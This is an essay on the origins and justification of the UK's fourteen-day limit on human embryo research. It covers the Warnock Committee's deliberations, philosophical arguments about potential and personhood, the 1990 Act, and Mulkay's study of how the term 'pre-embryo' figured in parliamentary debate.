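An embryo younger than fourteen days certainly cannot feel. In McLaren's timetable, the neural groove, the first trace of a nervous system, appears by the seventeenth day, and the folds that will become the spinal cord appear about five days later. Smith and Brogaard date the rudimentary brain stem to between days 40 and 43 and the beginnings of sentience to about the twentieth week.

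These dates support research on early embryos but give no reason to stop at the streak. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, recounts that the Warnock report took the start of neural development, at about day seventeen, and subtracted a few days so that there was "no possibility of the embryo feeling pain". That margin is very wide, because neural development starts as a groove in a sheet of cells, long before there is a working brain. *Should We Extend the 14 Day Period for Cultivating Human Embryos*, a commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, finds that many people mistake the streak for the nervous system itself. Warnock may have encouraged this mistake, since her BBVA essay described the streak as becoming the beginnings of the spinal cord.

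Feeling is also a doubtful guide to moral status. As Chan observes, a creature's ability to feel pain is a reason not to make it suffer, but does not by itself rule out research, and most countries allow experiments on animals that can certainly feel. Being unable to feel does not remove a person's moral claims either, since surgeons may not do whatever they like to a patient under anaesthetic. Supporters of research can reply that the patient has a brain, a past and a life to return to, though opponents will point out that the embryo also has a life ahead of it.

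### Potential and the later limits

Many opponents of research regard that future as the central issue. The philosopher Jim Stone admits that a fetus has fewer abilities than many adult animals, and infers that any strong claim it has to protection must rest on its potential to become an adult human being. *The Supposed Rights of the Fetus*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, examines his argument in detail.

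Many things have potential of some kind, so those who argue from potential have to say which kind counts. Eberl (2010) distinguishes active potentiality from passive potentiality, which a thing has if something outside it can change it into something else. A block of marble has only the passive potential to become a statue, because a sculptor has to carve it. Opponents of embryo research hold that an embryo directs its own development and so has active potentiality. But an embryo in a laboratory will not become anybody unless a doctor transfers it to a womb, as the Progress Educational Trust's commentator remarked about research embryos. Tonti-Filippini would regard the womb as a favourable environment, which the embryo needs much as an infant needs food and warmth. This is a reasonable answer about the embryo's nature, but it does not show that anyone has a duty to provide a womb.

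In *Warnock versus Powell (and Harradine)* (1988), the Oxford philosopher Michael Lockwood criticised the reasoning behind both the committee's recommendations and Powell's bill. He argued that potential counts only in combination with identity. A thing has a claim based on a future life only if it will itself live that life. A sperm and an egg can together give rise to a person, but neither of them will be that person. The abstract of *The Potential of the Human Embryo* (2007) similarly holds that an embryo's potential carries moral weight only if it is active, morally relevant and identity-preserving. Anyone who appeals to potential must therefore still show that the embryo and the later child are the same individual.

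Lockwood thought they are not. On his view a person continues to exist through the survival of the parts of the brain that sustain a mental life, so none of us was ever an embryo without a brain, although each of us grew from one. The streak then has no importance in itself, and research could continue until the relevant parts of the brain begin to form. By Smith and Brogaard's dates, even the brain stem does not appear for almost six weeks. *Lockwood on human identity and the primitive streak* (1997), a critical reply, objected that Lockwood's defence of potentially damaging experiments committed him to several controversial theses. Smith and Brogaard reject brain-based beginnings in general, because a change in one part of an organism does not ordinarily create a new organism. But they do not rule the idea out, and they admit that something similar may be true of death. Anyone who thinks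 a human being ends when the brain fails has some reason to think one begins when the brain forms.

John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester, drew the line much later. In *The Value of Life* (1985) he defined a person as a being capable of valuing its own existence. No embryo can do that, whether or not it has a primitive streak, and neither can a newborn baby. Harris accepted that newborns are therefore not persons, but most supporters of embryo research would not. He rejected the argument from an embryo's potential to become a person by pointing out that we will all die, which is no reason to treat us as dead now. If Harris is right, an embryo's moral status is never a reason to stop research on it, though pain might be one once the embryo could feel it.

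### The moral premise

Lockwood and Harris disagreed with Warnock, and with each other, about what gives a being its moral status. No observation of an embryo can settle that question, and neither reached his conclusions by finding errors in McLaren's embryology. The claims about the placenta, twins and nervous tissue are biological, except for the inference that an embryo that can divide is not an individual, which is philosophical. The premise that only an individual can have a person's status is moral. It is the least disputed of the five steps, because persons can be counted, but it justifies allowing research only if nothing short of a person deserves protection.

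Ford, the clearest example, argued at book length that no human person exists before the primitive streak, yet he opposed destructive experiments on embryos. As a Catholic, he thought it wrong to interrupt the process by which God creates a person, even before the person existed. He also held that people should give the embryo the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Fisher noticed that this second reason fits badly with the book, since Ford had called an earlier beginning all but impossible, which left little room for doubt. That objection doesn't affect the first reason, which shows that a person can accept the whole biological case for the category and still regard the research as wrong.

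Smith and Brogaard also decline to draw any ethical conclusion directly from their date, noting that killing a human being is sometimes justified and that a human being may begin to exist before it has any rights. Chan makes a related point about the fourteen-day limit. If no single individual exists before the primitive streak, it does not follow that one with full moral claims exists after it. The argument for the category can therefore support research on early embryos without giving any reason to forbid research on older ones.

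Warnock understood this better than some of her allies. Many people wanted research halted until scientists could show when life begins. She recalled telling them repeatedly that this was the wrong question, and that the right one was when, in a gradual development, "do we begin to think of it as something that merits protection". Opponents of the research also argued from gradual development, saying that it left no place for a line after fertilisation. But a gradual process can still have important stages, and fertilisation itself takes about a day.

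Naming one of those stages cannot settle its moral status either. Ford adopted the terms "pro-embryo" and "pre-embryo" in his book, but according to Fisher, two of the scientists who had advised Ford, Short and Trounson, told an Australian Senate committee that such terms were quite arbitrary. *Arbitrary partitions of prenatal life* (1990), a review in the journal Human Reproduction, extended the objection to "embryo" and "fetus", which also divide a continuous process at arbitrary points, and warned against using such terms to assign moral value. In *Before I Was an Embryo, I Was a Pre-Embryo* (1995), Jones and Telfer wanted to keep the biological distinction but drop the prefix, which for some people implied a lower moral value, so they proposed "embryo-placenta" and "embryo-fetus" instead. Someone who believes in a right to life from fertilisation could use both of these terms without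 changing any of their conclusions.

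## Why the limit was set at fourteen days

Biological facts could not settle when an embryo begins to deserve protection, but a law that allowed research needed a point at which research had to stop. Fourteen days was already a familiar proposal when the Warnock Committee first met. The committee's choice is usually attributed to the primitive streak, which appears at about fourteen days, but an American board had given a different reason for the same limit. The committee's surviving papers, which Franklin found in a government repository in Burnley in 2016, suggest that the committee arrived at the limit less directly than the usual explanation implies.

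### An American precedent

In 1977 Vanderbilt University applied to the United States Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) for funding for research on human IVF. The department's regulations forbade such funding until an Ethics Advisory Board had advised on whether the work was ethically acceptable. After Louise Brown's birth the department asked the board to consider human IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. Richard McCormick, one of its thirteen members, later sat on the American Fertility Society's committee.

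The fourteen-day limit appears among the conclusions of the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The board found research on human embryos acceptable if its main aim was to make embryo transfer safe and effective, if the donors of eggs and sperm had given informed consent, and if nobody kept an embryo in the laboratory beyond "the stage normally associated with the completion of implantation". It put that stage at fourteen days after fertilisation. The board used "acceptable" to mean "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted".

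In its comments on these conditions, the board gave no reason for stopping at the end of implantation. Its members agreed that embryos deserve "profound respect" but not necessarily all the rights of persons, a view that could support a limit at almost any early stage. Its expert advisers disagreed about where to stop. Leon Kass opposed any invasive research on embryos. Samuel Gorovitz thought the capacity to feel was what mattered, but he would have stopped long before that capacity develops, near the point where cells begin to differentiate. Grobstein classed human tissue with no reasonable prospect of awareness as "human materials rather than human beings or persons". The theologian Charles Curran came closest to the board's answer. He held that truly human life is present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, and that keeping embryos alive beyond then raised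 "insurmountable ethical problems".

Loseva and Gladyshev (2024), in *The beginning of becoming a human*, call the American choice arbitrary and say that by the fourteenth day the embryo should have implanted but could not yet have formed differentiated tissues. The board also seems to have rounded up, since McLaren, in the paragraphs that Warnock reprinted, dated the end of implantation to between the eleventh and thirteenth days.

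The American conditions never took effect, but fourteen days soon had backers in Britain. The Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association both recommended the limit in guidelines, and some organisations endorsed their advice in evidence to the Warnock Committee. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined 97 submissions relevant to embryo research, most of which the House of Commons Library has since mislaid. She counted 33 in favour of research, 36 against and 28 with no clear position. The Maternity Alliance supported fourteen days, partly because the nervous system would not have begun to develop by then. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh suggested twenty-one days, and the medical faculty at Glasgow wanted research to stop before implantation. According to Franklin's files, the Home Office's Chief Inspector proposed twenty days.

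### The meeting of 9 November 1983

Fifteen of the committee's sixteen members met on 9 November 1983 at the health department's headquarters in south London to spend the day discussing experiments on embryos. The first major item was a one-page count of letters. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos, so opponents outnumbered supporters by more than fifty to one. The count is weak evidence of public opinion, because people who are content with a medical treatment seldom write to a minister to say so, and the organisations in Hammond-Browning's sample divided almost evenly. But some of the letters had gone to ministers and MPs, who would decide what to do with the committee's recommendations.

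The civil servants in the committee's secretariat had set out the choices in Paper 57, the document that mentions a "pre-embryonic period". One of its eleven questions for members was whether research should stop at five to six days, when implantation begins; at eleven to twelve days, when it ends; or at fourteen days. Franklin's summary of the list gives a biological event for each of the two earlier dates but none for fourteen days.

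The secretariat also explained why members could not simply base the limit on how long an embryo would survive in a dish. Research would have to take place "within certain clearly defined limits" if the public was to accept it. Supporters of research often proposed such limits, but they tended to base them on how long anyone could currently keep an embryo alive, not on any "qualitative difference" between an embryo before the limit and one after it. The secretariat called these cut-off points "somewhat arbitrary", because a technical breakthrough could overturn the rationale for them. If the law had stopped research at seven days because embryos died at seven days, a scientist who kept one alive for ten would have removed the only reason for the rule.

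Another document for the meeting, Paper 59, had a two-page annex that could supply a qualitative difference. Annex A has a page of text and a diagram of twelve numbered drawings. The first eight run from fertilisation to implantation. The last four all show the formation of the embryonic disc, from different angles and at different scales. The disc is the plate of cells in which the primitive streak later appears, and the text stresses how few cells, all of them inside the disc, form the embryo proper. Someone put the diagram together in a hurry, with ballpoint pen, correction fluid and what look like cut-outs from a photocopied textbook. Franklin thinks the diagram derives from McLaren's lost discussion paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", although the handwriting is not McLaren's.

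Franklin also thinks the committee went on to follow the path of Annex A almost exactly. The annex must have helped members see a division within the early embryo. But the division in the last drawings falls on about the eleventh day, and by Franklin's description the sequence ends with the disc, not the streak. A member who had only Annex A to go by could as easily have chosen eleven or twelve days, one of the options in Paper 57. The annex was a reason to draw a line somewhere in the second week, but the case for the fourteenth day had to come from elsewhere.

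Warnock did not believe that the nature of the embryo required any limit. After the October meeting Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, told colleagues in a memo that Warnock "personally can find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage". Croft added that Warnock recognised that public feeling was strong enough to require controls and probably a cut-off point. Croft expected the choice of that point to be the most contentious issue at the November meeting. Instead she found the meeting the most constructive the committee had held, though members did not agree on a number.

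### The December decision and the dissents

The committee agreed on fourteen days at its next meeting, on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members suggested it because they felt that scientists widely regarded it as a reasonable limit. The minutes also record that by fourteen days an embryo in the womb would have finished implanting and the primitive streak would have just begun to form. Members agreed that the wording of the limit should refer to both events as well as the number of days.

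Minutes compress a discussion, so the order of the reasons may mean little. It matters more that the reasons kept changing while the number stayed the same. The American board had relied on implantation. In December, the British committee relied on scientific opinion, implantation and the streak. In the published report, according to Hammond-Browning, the majority relied on the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development. Loseva and Gladyshev, like Chan, instead trace the number to the first signs of a nervous system. This suggests that members found fourteen days attractive first and looked for its best justification afterwards. Croft gave the biology a larger role when Franklin and a colleague interviewed her in 2008. She thought that a discussion of when individuality is established had persuaded most members, though only that fourteen days was "as good a cut-off point as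 any".

The committee's seven dissenters were mainly concerned with whether embryos should be used or created for research, not with the number of days. The three who opposed all research thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. One of them was John Marshall, a professor of neurology and the committee's Roman Catholic member, whose minority report Warnock later called "admirable". The anti-abortion group LIFE complained that the dissenters' objections were "woefully weak-kneed". The other four objected only to creating embryos for research, an objection that an age limit did not address.

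The fourteen-day limit therefore did not reconcile the committee's own members. It was better suited to people outside the committee who were uneasy about research but not opposed to it in principle. Croft believed that most people had been happy about Louise Brown's birth, and that their feelings became "fuzzy" only as the science moved away from helping a couple to have a baby. She thought part of the inquiry's purpose was to set definite limits to that fuzziness.

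### Counting days

Warnock had found biological reasons for a limit, but she did not want the limit itself to depend on biology. In a 2008 interview with Franklin, she explained that a developmental stage would always be open to dispute. Another scientist might propose a different stage as more important, or someone might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. "The essential thing was to have a line", she said. Crossing it would be a crime, so it had to be obvious where the line was, and anybody could count days on a calendar.

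Loseva and Gladyshev report that she later admitted thirteen or fifteen days would have done as well, and that she chose fourteen because "everyone can count up to 14" and a fortnight is easy to remember. She also told the Progress Educational Trust's conference that the choice was not totally arbitrary, since it took account of the embryo's development. The two statements are compatible, because the embryo's development narrowed the choice to a range of several days and she picked fourteen from that range for convenience.

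Croft was franker about the weakness of this reasoning. "There isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special", she said, and so the justification for fourteen days was "a bit tortuous". The committee did not want to say it had chosen fourteen days because embryos could not survive longer in the laboratory, since that position would collapse as soon as "some clever person" kept one going for twenty-one. It needed another justification, and she did not think the one it found would stand up intellectually in the long run. Croft was speaking a quarter of a century later, but her account closely matches what the secretariat wrote in Paper 57 at the time.

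Parliament kept both the biological marker and the calendar. Under section 3 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The section then lays down that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" not later than the end of "the period of 14 days beginning with the ...", leaving out any time the embryo spends in storage. (Gametes are eggs and sperm.)

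Under these provisions, research must stop when the streak appears or at the end of the fourteenth day, whichever comes first. If the streak has not appeared by then, the law treats it as having appeared. A late-developing embryo therefore gains no extra time, which answers Warnock's worry. Hammond-Browning quotes an earlier essay in which Franklin called the actual appearance of the streak "legally irrelevant", because the period of fourteen days had displaced it. That is true only of a late streak, since an early one still ends the research. In practice this makes little difference, because the streak normally appears on the fourteenth or fifteenth day, when the statutory period is about to end or has just ended.

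The period is also slightly shorter than fourteen full days, because the day of mixing counts as the first day. If an embryologist adds sperm to an egg at noon on 1 March, the period ends at midnight at the end of 14 March, thirteen and a half days later. Time in frozen storage does not count, so an embryo frozen after five days and thawed ten years later still has about nine days left. The Act uses the word "embryo" throughout, which shows that a legal limit on an embryo's age does not require a separate name for the time before the limit.

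### Whether the limit was arbitrary

Cavaliere recounts that critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, arguing that nobody could find a morally significant difference between embryos of thirteen, fourteen and fifteen days. Those who supported research thought it should continue for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive, while those who opposed it thought it should never begin.

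The limit also did not prevent any research that scientists could do at the time. The Ethics Advisory Board had noted in 1979 that nobody could culture a human embryo beyond the blastocyst stage, and Cavaliere puts the longest survival before 2016 at about seven days. The committee allowed researchers roughly twice as long as they could use. Chan, quoted by Hammond-Browning, calls it "fortuitous" that most of the useful research could be done before a plausible biological marker appeared. A cynic could conclude that the scientists gave up only research they could not yet do, in return for permission to do all the research they wanted.

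The cynic is right that the limit restricted no research at first, but the committee probably did not intend this. The secretariat had told members to expect technical breakthroughs. According to the Progress Educational Trust, they never imagined that it would take more than thirty years for anyone to keep an embryo alive for thirteen days. Members evidently expected the limit to restrict research much sooner than it did. The committee also had good reason to act early, because a prohibition is easier to agree on before any laboratory depends on the work it would stop.

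The complaint that the limit was "arbitrary" can mean that the committee had no good reason to draw a line at all, or that it had no good reason to draw it at fourteen days. The voting age shows the difference. People don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, and a country could choose seventeen or nineteen without doing anyone a serious injustice. But it has excellent reasons to fix some age, because otherwise officials would have to judge each citizen's maturity. Warnock preferred counting days to using stages of development for the same kind of reason.

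The committee's reasons for setting a limit mostly concerned people rather than embryos. It wrote in its report, as quoted by Hammond-Browning, that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Inspectors also have to be able to tell whether a laboratory has broken the law, and scientists who risk prosecution have to know in advance what it forbids. The philosopher John Harris objected to giving public feelings this much weight, since not every feeling is a moral one or deserves respect. His objection is serious if the feelings are supposed to show what an embryo is owed, but weaker if they show only what kind of law people will trust. Warnock privately saw no objection to research at any stage, so public feeling must have been almost her only reason for a limit.

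The choice of day was arbitrary only within a limited range. Someone who cares about implantation would want to stop at about the eleventh to thirteenth day, someone who cares about individuality at the fourteenth or fifteenth, and someone who cares about the nervous system by the seventeenth. All three could accept fourteen days, but none would have accepted forty. This helped the committee, which had decided not to say when life begins, because its members did not have to agree on which event mattered.

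Some critics think that none of these events matters. Harris held that the streak makes no difference to an embryo's potential and "just makes clear how many potential human beings are present", and many opponents of research agreed. A limit of thirteen or fifteen days would not have satisfied those opponents either, because they thought the whole range was wrong. Their objection is about what gives an embryo its moral status, so calling the limit arbitrary understates it.

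Franklin makes the bolder argument that arbitrariness is a crucial feature of any law, because laws must be changeable to endure. But a line does not have to be arbitrary to be changeable, since Parliament can change a law that rests on excellent reasons just as easily as one that does not. Candour about how people chose the line does help. If lawmakers admit that they settled on fourteen days because it was clear, cautious and widely acceptable, others can later argue for moving the line in the same terms. Presenting the line as a fact of nature would force anyone who wanted to move it to pretend to have discovered a different fact.

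The committee was only partly candid. It admitted in print that it wanted a precise limit to calm the public, but it justified the particular day by pointing to the streak, and its secretary kept her doubts to herself or in closed files. Franklin concedes that this was somewhat disingenuous, and regards the supposed biological basis as the weakest part of the settlement. She thinks a future limit could rest openly on what society has agreed. *The 14 day rule and human embryo research* (Franklin and Jackson, 2024) likewise counts reliance on sociological as well as scientific principles among the limit's most important features. Franklin and Jackson may be right about why the limit lasted, but MPs in 1990 would have found it harder to defend a limit that the committee described as a convenient number than one that seemed to follow from embryology.

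A limit can also become less arbitrary with use. Warnock would have accepted thirteen or fifteen days in 1983, but when researchers approached the limit in 2016, she opposed extending it and told the Progress Educational Trust's audience that the public needed more time to understand the work. By then, people with misgivings about embryo research had tolerated it for a quarter of a century, some of them presumably because they trusted that it would stop at fourteen days.

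## Mulkay's account of how the category prevailed in Parliament

Few of the politicians who voted on embryo research knew any embryology. Mulkay asked how the scientists' distinctions reached these politicians and how they used them. He examined the term itself in a 1994 article, "The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo", and in his 1997 book he treated it as one of many influences on the result.

Mulkay's argument starts from a problem that the Warnock Committee left to its allies. The committee had proposed experiments that would destroy what it called embryos, and anyone who took an embryo to be the earliest form of a human being heard a proposal to experiment on human beings. Some scientists then began to describe the first two weeks differently. Mulkay cited McLaren's argument in Nature that "the embryo doesn't exist for the first two weeks after fertilization", when there is only a mass of cells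 generated by the egg. As the term "pre-embryo" spread, he wrote, it helped to resolve the moral problem "by convincing people and/or by enabling them to express their conviction" that scientists were using "an unformed, albeit human, bio mass" rather than experimenting on human beings.

Opponents of the research have treated that sentence as proof of a trick. First Things' *Politicizing Science*, which quotes it, calls the term "a triumph of propagandist politics over scientific integrity". But Mulkay was describing the word's effect, and he did not write there that the description was false or that the people who used it were dishonest.

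### The records and the method

For *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research*, Mulkay (1996) worked from documents. He lists ten parliamentary debates, five in each House, from the Lords debate on the Warnock report in October 1984 to the Commons votes of April 1990. He also had 85 newspaper and magazine items from the last six months of the campaign. Alan Handyside, an embryologist at the Hammersmith Hospital, passed these on to him. Handyside's own research depended on the vote, but he probably did not select the items, since a cuttings agency had gathered them from all the national papers and some provincial ones.

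Mulkay compared how people on opposite sides described the same thing, and asked what each description allowed the speaker to conclude. He looked for patterns that recurred from speech to speech, which he called "discursive regularities". *The politics of cloning*, a later study of Parliament's debates on stem cells, adopted the term.

The embryo debates suit this method well because participants used different words for the same thing, what grows in a laboratory dish in the first days after fertilisation. The petitioners of February 1985 opposed anything that would violate the embryo's dignity, and referred to the embryo as "his/her". Later the same morning, Powell called it "a thing, however it may be defined". In 1989 the Lord Chancellor read the Lords a Royal Society pamphlet that promised tests on "developing eggs" and, in the same speech, a document in which the Interim Licensing Authority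 wrote of "pre-embryos". An embryologist would learn nothing about the cells from the choice of words. But a speaker who refers to "his/her" dignity has already more or less ruled out the experiment, while testing a developing egg hardly seems to need a defence.

### The debates of 1984 and 1985

Supporters of research began by talking about its benefits. Lord Glenarthur, the junior health minister who opened the Lords debate, mentioned both the hopes that IVF had raised and "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard 1984). In the Commons that year Michael Meacher, speaking for Labour, said research might lead to fewer miscarriages, an understanding of birth defects and of how cells become cancerous, and remedies for genetic disease. In the passage that Mulkay quotes, Meacher did not say what an embryo is. Dafydd Wigley, the Welsh nationalist who interrupted Powell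 in February 1985, did not say either. He objected that the bill would stop work on "in vitro embryos of up to 14 days" and end the hopes of thousands of families with disabled children. Wigley was already using the 14-day limit, but he had no separate name for the embryo before that point.

Listing the benefits of research could not answer the petitioners, because they believed that the embryo was a human being with a right to life. Someone who believes that can accept that research has all these benefits and still oppose it. The petitioners also quoted the Warnock Committee in support, welcoming its recommendation that the law should protect the human embryo. Both sides could therefore claim to respect the embryo, and supporters of research had to explain how anyone could respect an embryo and still destroy it.

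Powell's objection was harder to answer. He conceded, as a layman, that experiments might yield useful knowledge, but he objected to destroying something when "the sole purpose or object is that it may be a human life". According to Hansard, he was also indignant that Parliament should hand the decision to a body of persons, "however eminent or distinguished", who would approve experiments case by case. His objection required only that the embryo exists in order to become a human being, whereas the petitioners' argument required it to be one already. The claim that there is no embryo for the first two weeks directly contradicts the petitioners but hardly weakens Powell's objection, because a member could accept all of McLaren's embryology and still share his revulsion.

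### The debates of 1988 to 1990

The opponents continued to use the term "unborn child". In December 1988 a member asked the Commons to recognise that people were increasingly worried about "experiments on unborn children" and misuse of the abortion law (Hansard, 1988). The following March the Duke of Norfolk brought an Unborn Children (Protection) Bill before the Lords. He argued that it was not premature, because two Queen's Speeches had passed without a government bill on the subject (Hansard, 1989). On the afternoon of the Commons vote in April 1990, members complained about receiving plastic foetuses in the post. One member defended the senders, saying the models were little "in comparison with what actually happens to the unborn child", before the Speaker interrupted (Hansard, 1990).

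These campaigners naturally treated embryo research and abortion as one subject. Mulkay (1997), in *The background to the debate*, traces their organisations to a lasting reaction against five permissive laws that Parliament passed between 1965 and 1969, including the Abortion Act.

To keep embryo research separate from abortion, supporters distinguished the two by the age of the embryo or fetus. In February 1990 the Labour MP Alice Mahon proposed a motion, which 41 members signed, asking colleagues not to add abortion amendments to the embryology bill. The motion used the category without the word "pre-embryo", stating that the arguments about late abortion were quite different from those about "the treatment of embryos in the 14 days after fertilisation" (UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation And Embryology* (1990)).

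Lord Mackay's speech to the Lords on 7 December 1989 shows how the category could enter a debate as a plain fact. As Lord Chancellor, he was introducing the bill for a government that took no side, and he said his first duty was to acquaint the House with the relevant facts. He explained the time limit in his own voice, telling peers that up to fourteen days "it is not clear which cells are destined to become the fetus" and which the placenta, and that the primitive streak is the visible sign of the difference. He turned to the case for research only after this, reporting its supporters' argument that the cells were undifferentiated until that point, so there was "no human identity as such to be destroyed".

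Hansard (1989) records that peers heard the biological description first, as common ground, and then the moral conclusion, as something one side inferred from it. The opponents' description was never presented as common ground. Mackay reported the claim that research amounts to destroying a child in the laboratory as something the opponents believed. He had not yet decided how to vote and was not trying to tilt the debate. He apologised in case he had given more time to the supporters, adding that in his experience as a judge the longer argument did not necessarily win.

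Mackay's common ground was also slightly oversimplified, since the outer cells of the blastocyst separate from the rest well before the streak appears. Clarke made the same simplification in the Commons four months later. It helped the supporters' case, because cells that stay wholly undifferentiated for a fortnight sound much less like an organism than a blastocyst does.

Mackay said "embryo" throughout this explanation, and "pre-embryo" only when he read from the Interim Licensing Authority's document, which described new ways to choose the "pre-embryos most likely to implant and develop into a healthy fetus". The word appears there as an ordinary noun in a report on progress in infertility treatment, and a peer could easily have missed that it was part of an argument.

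### Clarke on respect and the limit

When Clarke opened the Commons debate on 23 April 1990, he told members they would have to examine the meaning of terms such as "human life" and "embryo". He set out the two views, then said he could not "accept that the early embryo is a human personality" to which the criminal law must give protection. He was influenced by the embryo's tiny size and by the fact that it could occasionally become more than one person. He was also "advised" that a high proportion of embryos perish naturally at this stage.

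Clarke called this "essentially a layman's judgment", but most of what he based it on came from embryologists. This used scientific authority more effectively than an expert's ruling would have. When Tam Dalyell, a Labour member, asked whether the House could hear the professional opinion of the government's chief medical officer, Clarke replied that the officer was an adviser and had no policy of his own. Because the scientists described the embryo and a layman judged it, no member had to feel that scientists were dictating the answer. Powell's complaint about eminent persons was much harder to make against this kind of argument.

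Clarke did not use "pre-embryo" when he set out this argument. He spoke of the "early embryo", and once used his opponents' term, saying that before the streak he did not recognise "the unborn child" as a citizen entitled to absolute protection. He needed a stage of development with a weaker claim to protection than later stages, and he could describe it in anyone's terms.

David Alton, a Liberal Democrat and a leading opponent of abortion, asked whether Clarke believed that an embryo became a person after two weeks, with a right to the law's full support from then on. Saying yes would have committed Clarke to forbidding abortion after the second week. According to Hansard, Clarke replied that he was certainly not claiming that. He said that development was steady and continuous, that new rights came at various stages, and that the primitive streak was "a logical point beyond which it would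 be unwise to engage in research".

That answer shows how the fourteen-day limit let a politician like Clarke stop research at the streak without claiming that a person begins there, and allow it earlier without treating the embryo as nothing. He went on to say that all members, whatever their views, would agree that the embryo at this stage deserves respect "as a potential human being" and is not just another piece of tissue. In his speech, this respect amounted to requiring that researchers have an important purpose and a reasonable chance of achieving it, and that an authority judge each project separately.

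An opponent could fairly point out that this respect would not save any embryos, since research would destroy every one it used. But respect need not mean preservation. Many people think that a dead body deserves respect and also allow medical students to dissect it for a serious purpose and under rules. Clarke's position was consistent for someone who already believed that the early embryo is not a person. It gave members who believed otherwise no reason to accept research, and he admitted that for them the embryo's status "must be the end of the matter".

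Dame Elaine Kellett-Bowman, a Conservative, objected to a different word. Clarke had asked whether the law should protect the embryo from "the risk of perishing as part of a research programme". She told him that the bill was about "the destruction of embryos, not their natural perishing". He said that he did not mind "destruction", but that laboratories sometimes just allowed an embryo to perish, as so many do in nature. They agreed about what happens in the laboratory, but "perishing" likens the researcher's act to a natural loss that nobody tries to prevent, while "destruction" likens it to killing. Clarke could accept her word because his case depended on what the embryo was, which the verb did not change.

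### Changing a mind and giving it words

Mulkay's phrase about convincing people "and/or" enabling them to express a conviction combines two causal claims that are easily confused. A member might have opposed research in 1985 because she thought an embryo was a human being, then learned that for its first two weeks it was only a pre-embryo, concluded that no human being was there yet, and voted for research. Without the new description, she would have voted against it.

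Another MP may have always thought that a few cells cannot be a person, but be reluctant to tell his constituents that he favours destroying human embryos. The term "pre-embryo" gives him a respectable way to say what he already thinks. Without it, he might have voted for research anyway and made a clumsier speech, or he might have stayed away. The word could therefore affect the result by making him willing to turn up, even though it did not change his opinion.

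Clarke resembles the second member more than the first. He had voted against Powell's bill in February 1985, before the Voluntary Licensing Authority adopted "pre-embryo", so in 1990 he was giving reasons for a position he had already acted on. Evidence of persuasion would have to come from people who had been undecided or opposed. In *Embryo research and the slippery slope*, the last chapter of his book, Mulkay (1997) concludes that the research lobby attracted many undecided politicians and won the votes of a substantial number who had at first firmly opposed it.

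But a changed vote shows only that something influenced the member, and Mulkay attributed the lobby's success to "a combination of many different factors". His nine chapters cover subjects including the parties, the lobby, the press, women and men, religion and science fiction, and none has the pre-embryo in its title. *Political parties and ministerial tactics*, for instance, describes how opponents accused the government of "making consultation a substitute for action", and how ministers defended the delay by saying that they were neutral and that there was no consensus.

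Hansard is poor evidence of whether the term persuaded members or helped them express opinions they already held, because a member might give the same speech in either case. "And/or" was therefore an honest description of what Mulkay's material could support, although it leaves open the question most readers want answered. Even First Things, which regards the word as a disaster, makes a similar qualification, saying that inaccurate words can change moral perceptions or "at least provide a political rationalization" for the change.

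### Hope, fear and Frankenstein

Mulkay found two ways of talking about research in the final debate, one hopeful and one fearful. In *Rhetorics of Hope and Fear in the Great Embryo Debate* (1993), he connected them with different ideas of who belongs to the human community. If the embryo belongs, destroying it harms one member for the sake of others, and the prospect of cures does not excuse that. If it does not yet belong, the members whose interests are at stake are the infertile couple and the child who might inherit a disease. A name that places the embryo before the start of something human supports the hopeful view, though people can hold that view without the name.

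The hopeful side also had identifiable people to speak for. In June 1985 the Conservative David Crouch presented two petitions against Powell's bill from patients at the Bourn Hall clinic near Cambridge, with 59 signatures against the two million on the other side (Hansard (1985)). By April 1990 letters from patients and parents had become a regular part of the argument. David Steel, the former Liberal leader, cited one he had received that morning from the mother of a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. She pointed out that if Parliament prohibited research that destroyed embryos, parents could still have an abortion later in pregnancy. Steel thought such an abortion less desirable than the research, a judgement that embryos acquire stronger claims as they grow.

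Newspaper coverage changed in a similar way. When the government published its White Paper in November 1987, The Sun printed a still from a Frankenstein film, and Today announced a "Clamp on Frankenstein Scientists". Over the winter of 1989–90, both papers ran pictures of happy mothers with healthy IVF babies. Mulkay attributed this change to the research lobby, which had become better organised and was supplying the press with stories.

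Scientists nonetheless believed that horror stories were behind much of the opposition. Robert Edwards, the IVF pioneer, wrote in 1989 that the trouble had begun with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that Frankenstein loomed over every biological debate. Mulkay tested this against his records. Of the 85 press items, more than thirty strongly opposed embryo research, but only one of those drew openly on science fiction. It was an extract from Huxley that the Independent on Sunday printed six days after the Commons vote. In the five main debates between 1984 and 1988, opponents of research referred to science fiction four times and supporters six times.

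Opponents mostly mentioned Frankenstein only briefly. Lady Masham recalled a film about a man made in a laboratory who escaped and did terrible things. The Labour MP Dale Campbell-Savours imagined parents ordering a child who was tall, dark and athletic, "or perhaps even a Frankenstein monster if that is what one wants". Supporters used the monster to explain why other people disagreed with them. Frank Dobson, also of Labour, thought it "impinges heavily on our subconscious" and produces revulsion. He accepted that it might usefully put people on their guard, but he did not want it to blind them to the benefits of controlled research.

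Opponents could receive this treatment without mentioning Frankenstein. In 1988 the Conservative Sir Trevor Skeet predicted babies grown entirely outside the womb, cloning, and crosses between species, noting that agricultural scientists had already combined a sheep with a goat. Skeet did not refer to any novel or film, but Mulkay observed that his speech had the shape of a horror story, with a long time span and obsessive scientists whom the law could not restrain, and that this made it easy to dismiss as fiction.

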